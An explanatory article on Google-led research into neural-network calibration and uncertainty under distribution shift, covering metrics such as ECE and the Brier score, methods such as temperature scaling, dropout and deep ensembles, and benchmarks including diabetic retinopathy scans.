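# Google research on predictive uncertainty and reliability under distribution shift

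## Predictive uncertainty, calibration and distribution shift

Predictive uncertainty is how uncertain a machine-learning model's prediction is. A neural network that classifies inputs expresses this uncertainty through the probabilities it assigns to the possible classes. For a photograph of the back of an eye, a network might assign 0.9 to "healthy" and 0.1 to "diseased", and the larger number is its confidence. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at Google and their partners studied whether these probabilities remain reliable under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on.

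In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) train networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness. They train the networks on retina scans from the United States and test them on scans from India, which come from different patients and equipment and contain more noise. If a network's uncertainty about a scan is below a set threshold, its diagnosis is accepted without review. Otherwise, a doctor reviews the scan. This works only if the network is uncertain about the scans it gets wrong. If accuracy drops on the Indian scans but confidence does not, wrong diagnoses will be accepted without review.

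Most of the people behind this research worked at Google Research, many of them in its Brain team. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) compared existing methods on artificially shifted data. Eight of its nine authors were at Google Research and one was at DeepMind, a separate laboratory until it merged with the Brain team in April 2023 (Google DeepMind, 2023). Nado and colleagues followed in 2021 with *Uncertainty Baselines*, a code library for comparing methods in this way. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu et al., 2022), with 21 authors from Google and five from Oxford, turned to large pretrained models and called for "reliability", which it defines as doing well on uncertainty, robust generalization and adaptation to new data at once.

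### Measuring whether confidence is right

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(prediction is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, because hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence. The usual way out is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of all predictions:

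ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 72 right, then makes 100 at confidence 0.6 and gets 54 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.18 and 0.06. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.12.

The absolute value hides whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of models for satellite images, therefore also report mean confidence minus mean accuracy. In the example, this is 0.75 − 0.63 = 0.12, and the positive sign means the model is overconfident. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while others use bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers may come from the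 binning alone.

The Brier score uses all the probabilities a model gives, one prediction at a time:

Brier = Σ (p_k − t_k)²

The sum runs over the classes. Here p_k is the probability for class k, and t_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For example, a network might give a photo 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fox. If the photo shows a dog, the score is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. If it shows a cat, the score is 1.14. Scores range from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Ovadia and colleagues divide this sum by the number of classes in their printed formula, but not in their tables. They list a median of 0.733 for an ordinary network on corrupted pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and dividing by 1,000 would have kept every score at or below 0.002.

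The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability given to the true class only. Researchers usually flip the sign and average, which gives the negative log-likelihood, where lower values are again better. In the example it is 0.36 for the dog and 1.61 for the cat. If the network had given "cat" a probability of 0.001, it would be 6.9, and it has no upper limit. A few tiny probabilities can therefore dominate the average, which Ovadia and colleagues consider a drawback.

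Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gives the condition for scores where higher is better. If q is the true distribution and S(p, q) is the average score of a forecast p, then S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q), with equality only when p = q. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives a simple example with two classes. If the true chance of disease is q and the model predicts p, the expected score is 2q(1 − q) + 2(p − q)². The prediction affects only the second term, which is zero only when p = q.

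ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a useless model can get a perfect value. In the American test scans of Band and colleagues, 19.2% show sight-threatening disease. A program that ignores the image and always predicts "not sight-threatening" with confidence 0.808 is right on 80.8% of the scans. Its ECE is zero, but it never identifies a patient who needs treatment. A network that is right on 95% of scans and always has confidence 0.99 gets a worse ECE of 0.04. The Brier score correctly ranks the network ahead, at about 0.10 compared with 0.31 for the program.

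Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into three terms, which explain the difference. The score equals the spread of the labels, minus a credit for predictions that differ informatively from the base rate, plus a penalty for miscalibration. The constant program always predicts the base rate, so it gets neither the credit nor the penalty. ECE resembles the penalty term alone, but Ovadia and colleagues still report it because it is popular and intuitive.

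### Three kinds of shift

Which of these measures makes sense depends on how the new data differ from the old. Tran and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with the example of a network that has learned to name dog breeds from photographs.

If the model is then given drawings of dogs, it faces covariate shift. The inputs change, but the right answer for a given input does not, so a drawing of a poodle should still be labeled a poodle. The Indian retina scans are another example. Every input still has a correct label, so accuracy, ECE and the Brier score all apply, and ideally the model's confidence falls as its accuracy falls. This category only covers shifts that leave the label recoverable from the input. Lehmann and colleagues cover satellite images with synthetic cloud, and at full coverage there may be little left to recognize.

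A test set containing only terriers is an example of subpopulation shift, because each picture is of a familiar kind and only the mix has changed. Calibration can still get worse, because errors that cancel in an average over all breeds may not cancel on terriers alone. Suppose terriers make up a tenth of the original photos and the network has confidence 0.9 on every photo. If it is right on 72% of terriers and 92% of the rest, it is right on 90% overall, so its ECE is zero. On terriers alone, its ECE is 0.18.

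A coyote is an example of semantic shift, since it belongs to none of the classes the network was trained to recognize. No answer is right, so accuracy and the Brier score don't apply. Ovadia and colleagues instead look at how confidence is distributed over such inputs, and at the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal probability. Tran and colleagues test open-set recognition, the detection of inputs from unknown classes, using the network's highest predicted probability as the signal. Their measure amounts to the chance that a random image from a known class gets a higher confidence than a random image from an unknown class. Earlier papers often called this task "out-of-distribution detection", but Tran and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for all three kinds of shift.

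### Confidence from a single network

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw output for each class, and each output can be any number. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each output and dividing by the total. Raw outputs of 2 and 0 become 7.39/8.39 and 1/8.39, or 0.88 and 0.12. The simplest measure of confidence is the largest softmax probability.

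Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, explain why the softmax probability can be misleading. Training selects a single function, which also produces outputs for inputs outside the region covered by the training data. Its raw outputs may keep growing there. Raw outputs of 10 and 0 already give a softmax probability of 0.99995, even if the input resembles nothing in the training set.

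Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training. It divides all raw outputs by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 2, the outputs 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability, to 0.98 at T = 0.5. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. The chosen T is the one that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled examples that the network did not train on. Finding it takes a fraction of a second.

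Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling in 2017, after finding that the networks of the time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident, with an ECE of 0.165. Temperature scaling reduced that to 0.013, and reduced the ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019. A more flexible correction, which fits a matrix of numbers, overfitted the held-out data and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 0.255.

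In their explanation, a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network was already overfitting the log-likelihood. They found that greater depth, greater width and weaker regularization were associated with miscalibration, but did not claim to have shown the cause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction of its type.

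Guo and colleagues assume that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. They choose the single temperature, T, that works best on the held-out set, which contains no shifted inputs. If photographs need a temperature of 1.5 and drawings need 3, fitting T on photographs gives 1.5, even if the model is then used on drawings. Lehmann and colleagues fitted T on 400 clean satellite images and then added synthetic cloud. Temperature scaling could not make up for the resulting loss of calibration.

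Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration under shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image networks are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling corrects this well, and reduced the ECE of one network, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so a network that starts out underconfident can absorb some of that rise before it becomes overconfident. Fitting the temperature on clean data removes this margin, which is probably why temperature scaling increased the ECE of another network, EVA, by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of image corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. Hospitals also cannot rely on newer networks being underconfident. When Hekler and colleagues adapted such networks to photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the images, calibration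 error rose with classification error, as it did in older networks.

### Confidence from several predictions

The other standard methods make several predictions for the same input and average the probabilities, so confidence drops when the predictions disagree. If two predictions both assign 0.98 to "terrier", the average is 0.98, but if one assigns 0.98 to "terrier" and the other 0.98 to "poodle", the average is about 0.5 for each. Unlike a temperature, disagreement depends on the input, so it can at least respond to a shift that nobody foresaw.

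Monte Carlo dropout gets its predictions from one network. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units at each step, normally stops when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani keep it running, pass each input through the network many times with different units off, and average the results. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the networks that fit the data, weighting each by its probability given the data. The method works without retraining on any network trained with dropout.

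Variational Bayesian inference treats a network's weights, the numbers it learns, as random. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) gives each weight a learned mean and a learned spread instead of a single value. The exact Bayesian distribution over weights is far too hard to compute, so training approximates it with the closest match from a simple family of distributions. It does this by minimizing a loss that penalizes both a poor fit to the data and departure from an initial assumption about the weights. To make a prediction, the method draws several sets of weights and averages their outputs.

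Last-layer variants apply dropout or variational inference only in the last layer of the network. They take little extra compute because the earlier layers run only once per input, but this also means that every sampled prediction uses the same features. If the earlier layers give a coyote much the same features as a German shepherd, random variation in the last layer may not make the predictions disagree much.

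A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each network on the same data, but with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples, then average the predicted probabilities with equal weight. They suggest five networks as a default. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, as is common with other kinds of ensemble, made their results worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks do better with more data.

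The costs differ a good deal. Ovadia and colleagues list them for k averaged predictions, and relative to one ordinary network they come to this:

| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 1, plus a one-time fit | 1 |
| Last-layer dropout | 1, plus k − 1 extra runs of the last layer | 1 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 1, plus k − 1 extra runs of the last layer | 1, plus a second copy of the last layer |
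| Monte Carlo dropout | k | 1 |
| Variational inference | k | 2 |
| Deep ensemble | k | k |

Averaging the predictions of several networks does not guarantee reliability, since networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer. Lehmann and colleagues also tried an ensemble on their satellite images, but it did not counteract the loss of calibration under shift. However, its five members were only final layers on top of one shared, frozen network, so it was closer to a last-layer variant than to a deep ensemble in the original sense. Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks for each of their ensembles, which held up best in most of their tests.

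## The 2019 comparison of methods on artificially shifted data

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven ways of producing a network's probabilities: the plain softmax probability, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference, and deep ensembles of ten networks. They left out methods that need examples of unfamiliar inputs during training, because those methods have information that the others lack.

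The researchers used no shifted data to train or tune any method. On every dataset except ImageNet, an automatic search picked settings such as the learning rate and the dropout rate for each method, using the log-likelihood on held-out examples from the original source. The researchers then tested the trained networks on data they had altered by increasing amounts. Similarly, users have to choose a method and its settings before they know what shift will come.

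| Data | Task | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognize handwritten digits | Rotation or sideways movement |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small photographs (10 classes) | 16 corruptions at 5 strengths |
| ImageNet | Classify photographs (1,000 classes) | The same 16 corruptions at 5 strengths |
| 20 Newsgroups | Match a message to one of 10 discussion groups | Messages from 10 other groups, and unrelated text |
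| Criteo | Predict whether a user clicks on an ad | Random replacement of categories in the records |
| Bacterial DNA | Match a sequence to one of 10 classes of bacteria | Sequences from 60 other classes |

The corruptions, which include blur, noise and pixelation, are examples of covariate shift. Messages from unfamiliar groups and DNA from unfamiliar bacteria are examples of semantic shift. The advertising data consist of 37 million records, each with 13 numbers and 26 categories. The researchers gave each category a set probability of being replaced by a random one, to roughly imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

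### Corrupted photographs

Applying 16 corruptions at 5 strengths each produces 80 corrupted copies of each set of test photographs. The table gives the quartiles of expected calibration error (ECE) across these copies.

| ECE on corrupted copies | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
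| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

Dropout has a slightly lower ECE than ensembles on the easier copies of both datasets, and its median ECE on CIFAR-10 is also marginally lower. Ensembles are better calibrated on the harder copies. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, their ECE is about half that of dropout and a third of the plain network's. Temperature scaling, by contrast, helps less on the harder copies. On CIFAR-10, it cuts the median ECE by about 60% but the upper quartile by less than 40%.

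Ensembles also do best on the Brier score. Their median on CIFAR-10 is 0.299, compared with 0.349 for dropout, 0.392 for temperature scaling and 0.425 for the plain network. They also have the best median on ImageNet, 0.667, but dropout is the worst of the four on that dataset. Its median is 0.754, compared with 0.733 for the plain network and 0.726 for temperature scaling, and its lower and upper quartiles are also worse than theirs. This doesn't fit the paper's summary, in which dropout consistently beats temperature scaling.

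Dropout has a better ECE than the plain network on the same photographs, so miscalibration probably does not explain its poor Brier score. The score's other two terms are the spread of the labels, which is the same for every method, and a credit for informative predictions. This suggests that the dropout network was worse at telling the classes apart. Its settings may have contributed, since the automatic search for them did not cover ImageNet.

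Last-layer dropout also performs better under shift than the summary by Ovadia and colleagues suggests. The summary ranks it below the plain network, but on ImageNet its median Brier score (0.723) and median ECE (0.071) are both better than the plain network's and about level with temperature scaling's. On CIFAR-10, its median ECE of 0.136 is slightly worse than the plain network's. Last-layer variational inference has a worse median than the plain network on both datasets and both measures.

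The researchers tested whether ensembles did better simply because ten networks have ten times as many weights as one. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks for CIFAR-10, but the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. (Tran and colleagues later returned to the question with much larger, pretrained models.) Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five gave most of the benefit and needed half the computing resources of the ten used in the main tests.

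### Digits, advertising, text and DNA

On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift, because it was less often confidently wrong. This advantage did not carry over to harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, the researchers had to change the network's design and carefully tune its starting values to make the method work, and it still finished behind dropout and ensembles. They could not get it to work well on ImageNet or on the text network.

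On the advertising data, variational inference got a Brier score of 0.512 and an expected calibration error of 0.254 at all three quartiles, regardless of how much the researchers scrambled the records. Training had evidently failed, because about a quarter of the records are clicks, and a model that always predicted "no click" with full confidence would get nearly the same scores. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does little to predict their ranking on other datasets.

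Temperature scaling worsened results on the advertising data, raising the median Brier score from 0.385 to 0.391 and the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles had the best median Brier score, 0.366, but their ECE of 0.100 was no better than the plain network's. Dropout had the lowest ECE, 0.085, and its Brier score was better than that of ensembles once the researchers scrambled more than 60% of the categories.

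For the text test, the researchers trained a network on ten newsgroups, where its accuracy was 95.5%, and then gave it messages from ten others. Only ensembles were consistently more uncertain about the unfamiliar messages. Both last-layer methods made more confident errors than the plain network. Ensembles also did best on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacterial DNA, but fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

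### How shift changes confidence and accuracy

Ovadia and colleagues concluded from these tests that uncertainty estimates get worse as shift grows, whatever the method. Their photograph classifiers were all ResNets, which are convolutional networks, meaning they scan an image with small filters. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), also at Google, measured 180 networks from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Calibration error still generally rose as corruption grew stronger, but it rose more slowly in two newer designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer. In most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but better calibrated under strong corruption.

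Minderer and colleagues also qualify another conclusion from 2019, that good calibration on ordinary data does not usually carry over to shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues had compared methods on the same network. Minderer and colleagues compared different networks and found that those with the best calibration on ordinary photographs were also among the best calibrated on shifted ones. The two findings are compatible because a correction such as temperature scaling can fit the ordinary data closely without making the network more robust.

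Shift usually lowers a network's confidence less than its accuracy, and the size of the gap depends on the type of shift. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares corrupted images with images of subtypes that were missing from training, such as a new breed of dog for a network that only has to answer "dog". For the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on average for the corrupted images, but by only 9.9 for the unseen subtypes. Tests with artificial corruption, like those of 2019, can therefore understate how overconfident a network becomes under other shifts.

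Because confidence falls less than accuracy, the gap between them (confidence minus accuracy) rises with shift. Most of the networks of 2019 therefore became more overconfident, but an underconfident network at first becomes better calibrated. In this invented example, such a network starts with a gap of −0.09, which rises by 0.015 with each level of corruption:

| Strength of corruption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
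|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without temperature scaling | −0.090 | −0.075 | −0.060 | −0.045 | −0.030 | −0.015 |
| Gap with temperature scaling | 0 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.075 |

The example assumes that temperature scaling adds the same amount of confidence at every strength. Under this assumption, scaling helps at strengths 1 and 2, makes no difference at 3 and hurts at 4 and 5. In general, it helps until shift has raised the gap by half the original underconfidence.

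Hekler and colleagues found both effects in real networks. In the three newer, underconfident networks they studied (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT), ECE fell as corruption increased. It also fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected using ImageNet's original procedure. The ECE of three older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051 on the same photographs. Temperature scaling harmed EVA under strong corruption, as in the example, and ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs.

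The 2019 advertising result may have the same explanation. If the plain network was underconfident on ordinary records, temperature scaling would have raised its confidence before the scrambling made it overconfident.

Minderer and colleagues had already seen calibration improve under shift in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. It was the only family in their study trained with label smoothing, which makes a network less confident by spreading a little of the correct label's probability across all the classes. They argue that this sets a network up for a particular amount of shift rather than improving its calibration in general. They also trained networks with and without label smoothing, then applied temperature scaling to all of them. Those trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength of corruption.

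This objection does not fully account for the newer networks. Hekler and colleagues found that, after correction on ordinary photographs, these networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. Minderer and colleagues suspect that this robustness comes from the network's design, partly because increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect on a ResNet's calibration. Hekler and colleagues instead suspect the training, because the usual rise in calibration error returned when they adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to photographs of skin lesions. The question remains open because Minderer and colleagues varied the pretraining data only in tests on ordinary photographs, and Hekler and colleagues did not vary design and training separately.

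The original pattern still appears in a 2026 study, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. Calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs rises steadily with the strength of corruption for every method, and temperature scaling does much worse under severe corruption, especially noise.

### Averaging and exact Bayesian inference

The success of ensembles has held up better. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Averaging the predictions of three networks improved calibration under shift whichever correction they used. Averaging worked best when they applied temperature scaling to each network first. Scaling the average instead gave better calibration on ordinary data but worse calibration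 under shift.

The gap between confidence and accuracy probably explains this as well. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, while its accuracy is usually at least as high as theirs. Averaging well-calibrated networks therefore tends to produce an underconfident ensemble, whose accuracy can fall somewhat under shift before it becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling after averaging removes this margin. The trade-off is not specific to ensembles. When Lehmann and colleagues used a Gaussian process as the final layer for their satellite images, it roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

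Ovadia and colleagues attributed the advantage of averaging to its treatment of uncertainty about the network's weights. If that were the whole explanation, a closer approximation to Bayesian inference should do even better. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) tests this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that would reproduce the Bayesian distribution over weights exactly if it ran for long enough. On CIFAR-10, it took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data. The resulting average beat an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary photographs. On the 16 corruptions from the 2019 comparison, it was the least accurate of the methods tested, and under strong corruption even a single ordinary network beat it. With the strongest pixelation, it classified 44% of photographs correctly, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

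Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain the failure. Their argument starts from Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of a set of weights w after training proportional to two factors:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w)

The factor p(w) is the prior, the initial assumption about the weights, and is usually a normal distribution around zero. The other factor measures how well the weights fit the training data. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black (value 0) in every training image, so the weights they are multiplied by have no effect on the fit. If the prior treats each of these weights as independent of all the others, its distribution is the same after training as before.

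Bayesian averaging therefore gives this weight a random value from the prior in every network it samples. Ordinary training looks for the single most probable set of weights, in which this weight is zero. If noise then brightens the corners of a test image, the ordinary network multiplies the noise by zero, but in each sampled network the noise passes through random weights and disturbs the later layers.

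In a linear model, these random effects cancel out in the average because the weights are as often negative as positive, so the average prediction stays the same. But many neurons replace negative inputs with zero, which can prevent the effects from cancelling. Suppose the input to such a neuron should be 0, and the noise adds 2 in one sampled network and subtracts 2 in another. The outputs are 2 and 0, so their average is 1, while the output without noise would be 0.

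Izmailov and colleagues prove the same result for any linear dependence among the inputs, of which always-black pixels are the simplest case. For example, if two neighboring pixels are equal in every training image, the training data constrain only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights still takes random values from the prior, and it affects the predictions as soon as noise makes the pixels unequal. For convolutional networks, the argument applies to small patches of the image instead of the whole image.

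The researchers checked this by adding noise to MNIST in selected directions. Noise in the 50 directions in which the training images vary least hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the ordinary network. The two were similarly robust to noise in the 50 directions in which the images vary most.

Izmailov and colleagues reject one possible defense of the Bayesian average, that a network should be unsure about inputs unlike any it has seen. They argue that the corrupted images are still easy to recognize, so good uncertainty should not mean having little idea what they show. The failure is also clearer in accuracy than in calibration. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average had a better ECE on average than a single ordinary network, but a much worse one than an ensemble under strong corruption.

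Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary network. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, pushes the unconstrained weights towards zero. If every member ignores the corner pixels, so does their average. Even without weight decay, these weights stay at their starting values, which are usually small. The protection depends partly on these common training practices. When Izmailov and colleagues trained networks from larger starting weights without weight decay, the networks were less robust to most corruptions.

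Monte Carlo dropout avoids this problem for much the same reason, since it also starts from one ordinary network. The common form of variational inference partly avoids it. Because it gives each weight an independent spread, it cannot fix the sum of two weights while leaving their difference random, but it can still give the weight of a black pixel its full random spread. On MNIST with added noise, its accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 43.2% for the near-exact Bayesian average and 70.6% for an ordinary network. The good results of dropout and variational inference in 2019 are therefore weak evidence for Bayesian averaging itself, because some of their robustness comes from the ways they differ from it.

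The problem also has partial remedies. Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training data hardly vary. It raised the accuracy of a convolutional Bayesian network on noisy MNIST digits from 32.7% to 58.3%, although some other corruptions remained a problem. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) introduces ShiftMatch, a test-time correction that made Bayesian networks more robust to corruption than plain deep ensembles. It also improved the ensembles when applied to them.

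## Uncertainty Baselines and tests on naturally occurring shift

The 2019 comparison covered seven methods, and researchers soon proposed more. The new methods were hard to compare fairly with older ones because most of the available code had been written for a single paper's experiments. Two papers might test a method on the same photographs but with different networks, settings and preprocessing, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from the method itself. Some methods were also tuned more carefully than others. Nado and Tran (2021) point out in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* that later re-examinations often found that a simple baseline (an existing method used as a point of comparison) beat more sophisticated methods once it was well tuned.

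*Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared code library built by Google researchers. In 2021, the library held 83 tuned baselines, covering 19 methods and 9 tasks. The tasks include classifying photographs, detecting diabetic retinopathy, recognizing toxic comments on Wikipedia and sorting requests to a dialog system into 150 types. Each task has at least five metrics, such as accuracy, calibration error and prediction time. Coverage is uneven, with twelve methods for ImageNet but only three for the dialog requests.

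### How an experiment runs

Each baseline has its own training script, whose default settings are the best ones found in tuning. For example, the script for dropout on retina scans loads the images through a shared dataset module, builds a standard 50-layer network, trains it and saves the learned weights in a checkpoint file. A separate library, Robustness Metrics, then loads the checkpoint and computes the scores on ordinary and shifted data. To try a new idea, a researcher copies the script and changes the relevant lines.

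This arrangement standardizes the data, the preprocessing, the network and the evaluation, but it standardizes tuning less well. For the retina scans, Nado and colleagues document two rounds of 50 trials per method. For most other tasks, they refer readers to the papers that introduced each method, so some methods may have been tuned more thoroughly than others. As of October 2021, Nado and Tran had released complete tuning results and checkpoints only for the retina scans. Hardware can also affect the results. According to the library's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Uncertainty Baselines*, the number of processor cores often determines how many examples the network sees per training step.

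The 2021 paper does not rank the methods. One figure shows the accuracy and calibration error of eight baselines on ImageNet and three shifted versions of it, but Nado and colleagues left out the legend to discourage comparisons. They refer readers to the repository's leaderboards instead.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the repository as unarchived in April 2025, with its last change on April 29. OpenTrain AI's *Uncertainty Baselines*, a page about the paper's code, records a later change on February 2, 2026, and lists no tagged releases.

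### Cheaper substitutes for ensembles

A deep ensemble of four networks needs four times the storage of one. BatchEnsemble avoids most of this cost by giving all members the same large weight matrix W in each layer. Member i adjusts it with two small vectors of its own, r_i and s_i:

W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The weight in row a and column b is the product of the shared weight, entry a of r_i and entry b of s_i. If the shared weight is 3 and the two entries are 2 and −1, this member's weight is −6. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an ensemble of four members with separate matrices stores 4,000,000 numbers. BatchEnsemble stores 1,000,000 for the shared matrix and 2,000 for each member's vectors, or 1,008,000 in total. It saves little computation, because each input still passes through the network once per member. The members also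 have less freedom to differ than separately trained networks do.

SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, uses a single network and makes its uncertainty depend on the distance from the training data. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar outputs. Suppose the process has seen one training example without noise, its variance before training is 1, and the similarity between two inputs at distance d is exp(−d²/2). The variance of its output is then

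variance = 1 − exp(−d²)

The variance is 0 at the training example, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. SNGP divides the raw outputs by a factor that grows with the variance, so the factor acts like a temperature that differs for each input. TensorFlow's tutorial *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP* describes SNGP as a simple way to give a deep classifier the behavior of a Gaussian process while keeping its accuracy.

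The last layer can only measure distances between features, so SNGP also limits the size of the weights in the earlier layers to keep different inputs apart. In a ResNet, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If the weights are small enough that the corrections for two inputs differ by at most half the distance between the inputs, the outputs are at least half as far apart as the inputs. This prevents a block from merging two different inputs, but the guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten such blocks the outputs are only guaranteed to be about a thousandth as far apart as the original inputs.

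The heteroscedastic last layer handles label noise that varies between inputs, since people agree on the labels of some photographs more than others. It treats the raw outputs as random, predicts their mean and noise level for each input, and averages the softmax probabilities over many random draws. For example, raw outputs of 2 and 0 normally give a top probability of 0.88. If noise raises or lowers the difference between them by 4 with equal chance, the first output's probability is either 0.998 or 0.12, which averages to 0.56. During training, the network can account for a doubtful label by predicting more noise for that image, so fitting the label distorts its other predictions less.

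Noise of this kind is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains however much data the network has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model or its training. Band and colleagues separate the two by measuring how much the averaged predictions disagree:

entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

If two networks both assign 0.5 to terrier and 0.5 to poodle, the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns 0.98 to terrier and the other assigns 0.98 to poodle, the total is still 0.69, but about 0.6 of that comes from disagreement between the networks. A heteroscedastic layer models only the aleatoric part, so its output doesn't specifically indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

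The library also includes MIMO, which trains one network to classify several images at once. At test time, MIMO gives the network several copies of the same image and averages its predictions.

### Retina scans from another country

Artificial corruption is easy to control, but it differs from the changes hospitals encounter. The library's retinopathy benchmark, by Band and colleagues, tests a change of country and a change in disease severity. For the country shift, they trained networks on 35,126 American scans and tested them on 42,670 other American scans and 2,929 Indian ones. They compared an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, four forms of variational inference, and ensembles of three networks of each type. One form of variational inference has BatchEnsemble's structure but makes the small vectors random.

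The main test is selective prediction. The model refers its least certain cases to a doctor, and the researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. Referring cases at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average.

| Accuracy (%) | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
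| Dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Variational inference | 85.7 | 94.5 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6 | 97.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Ensemble of variational networks | 87.8 | 95.4 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

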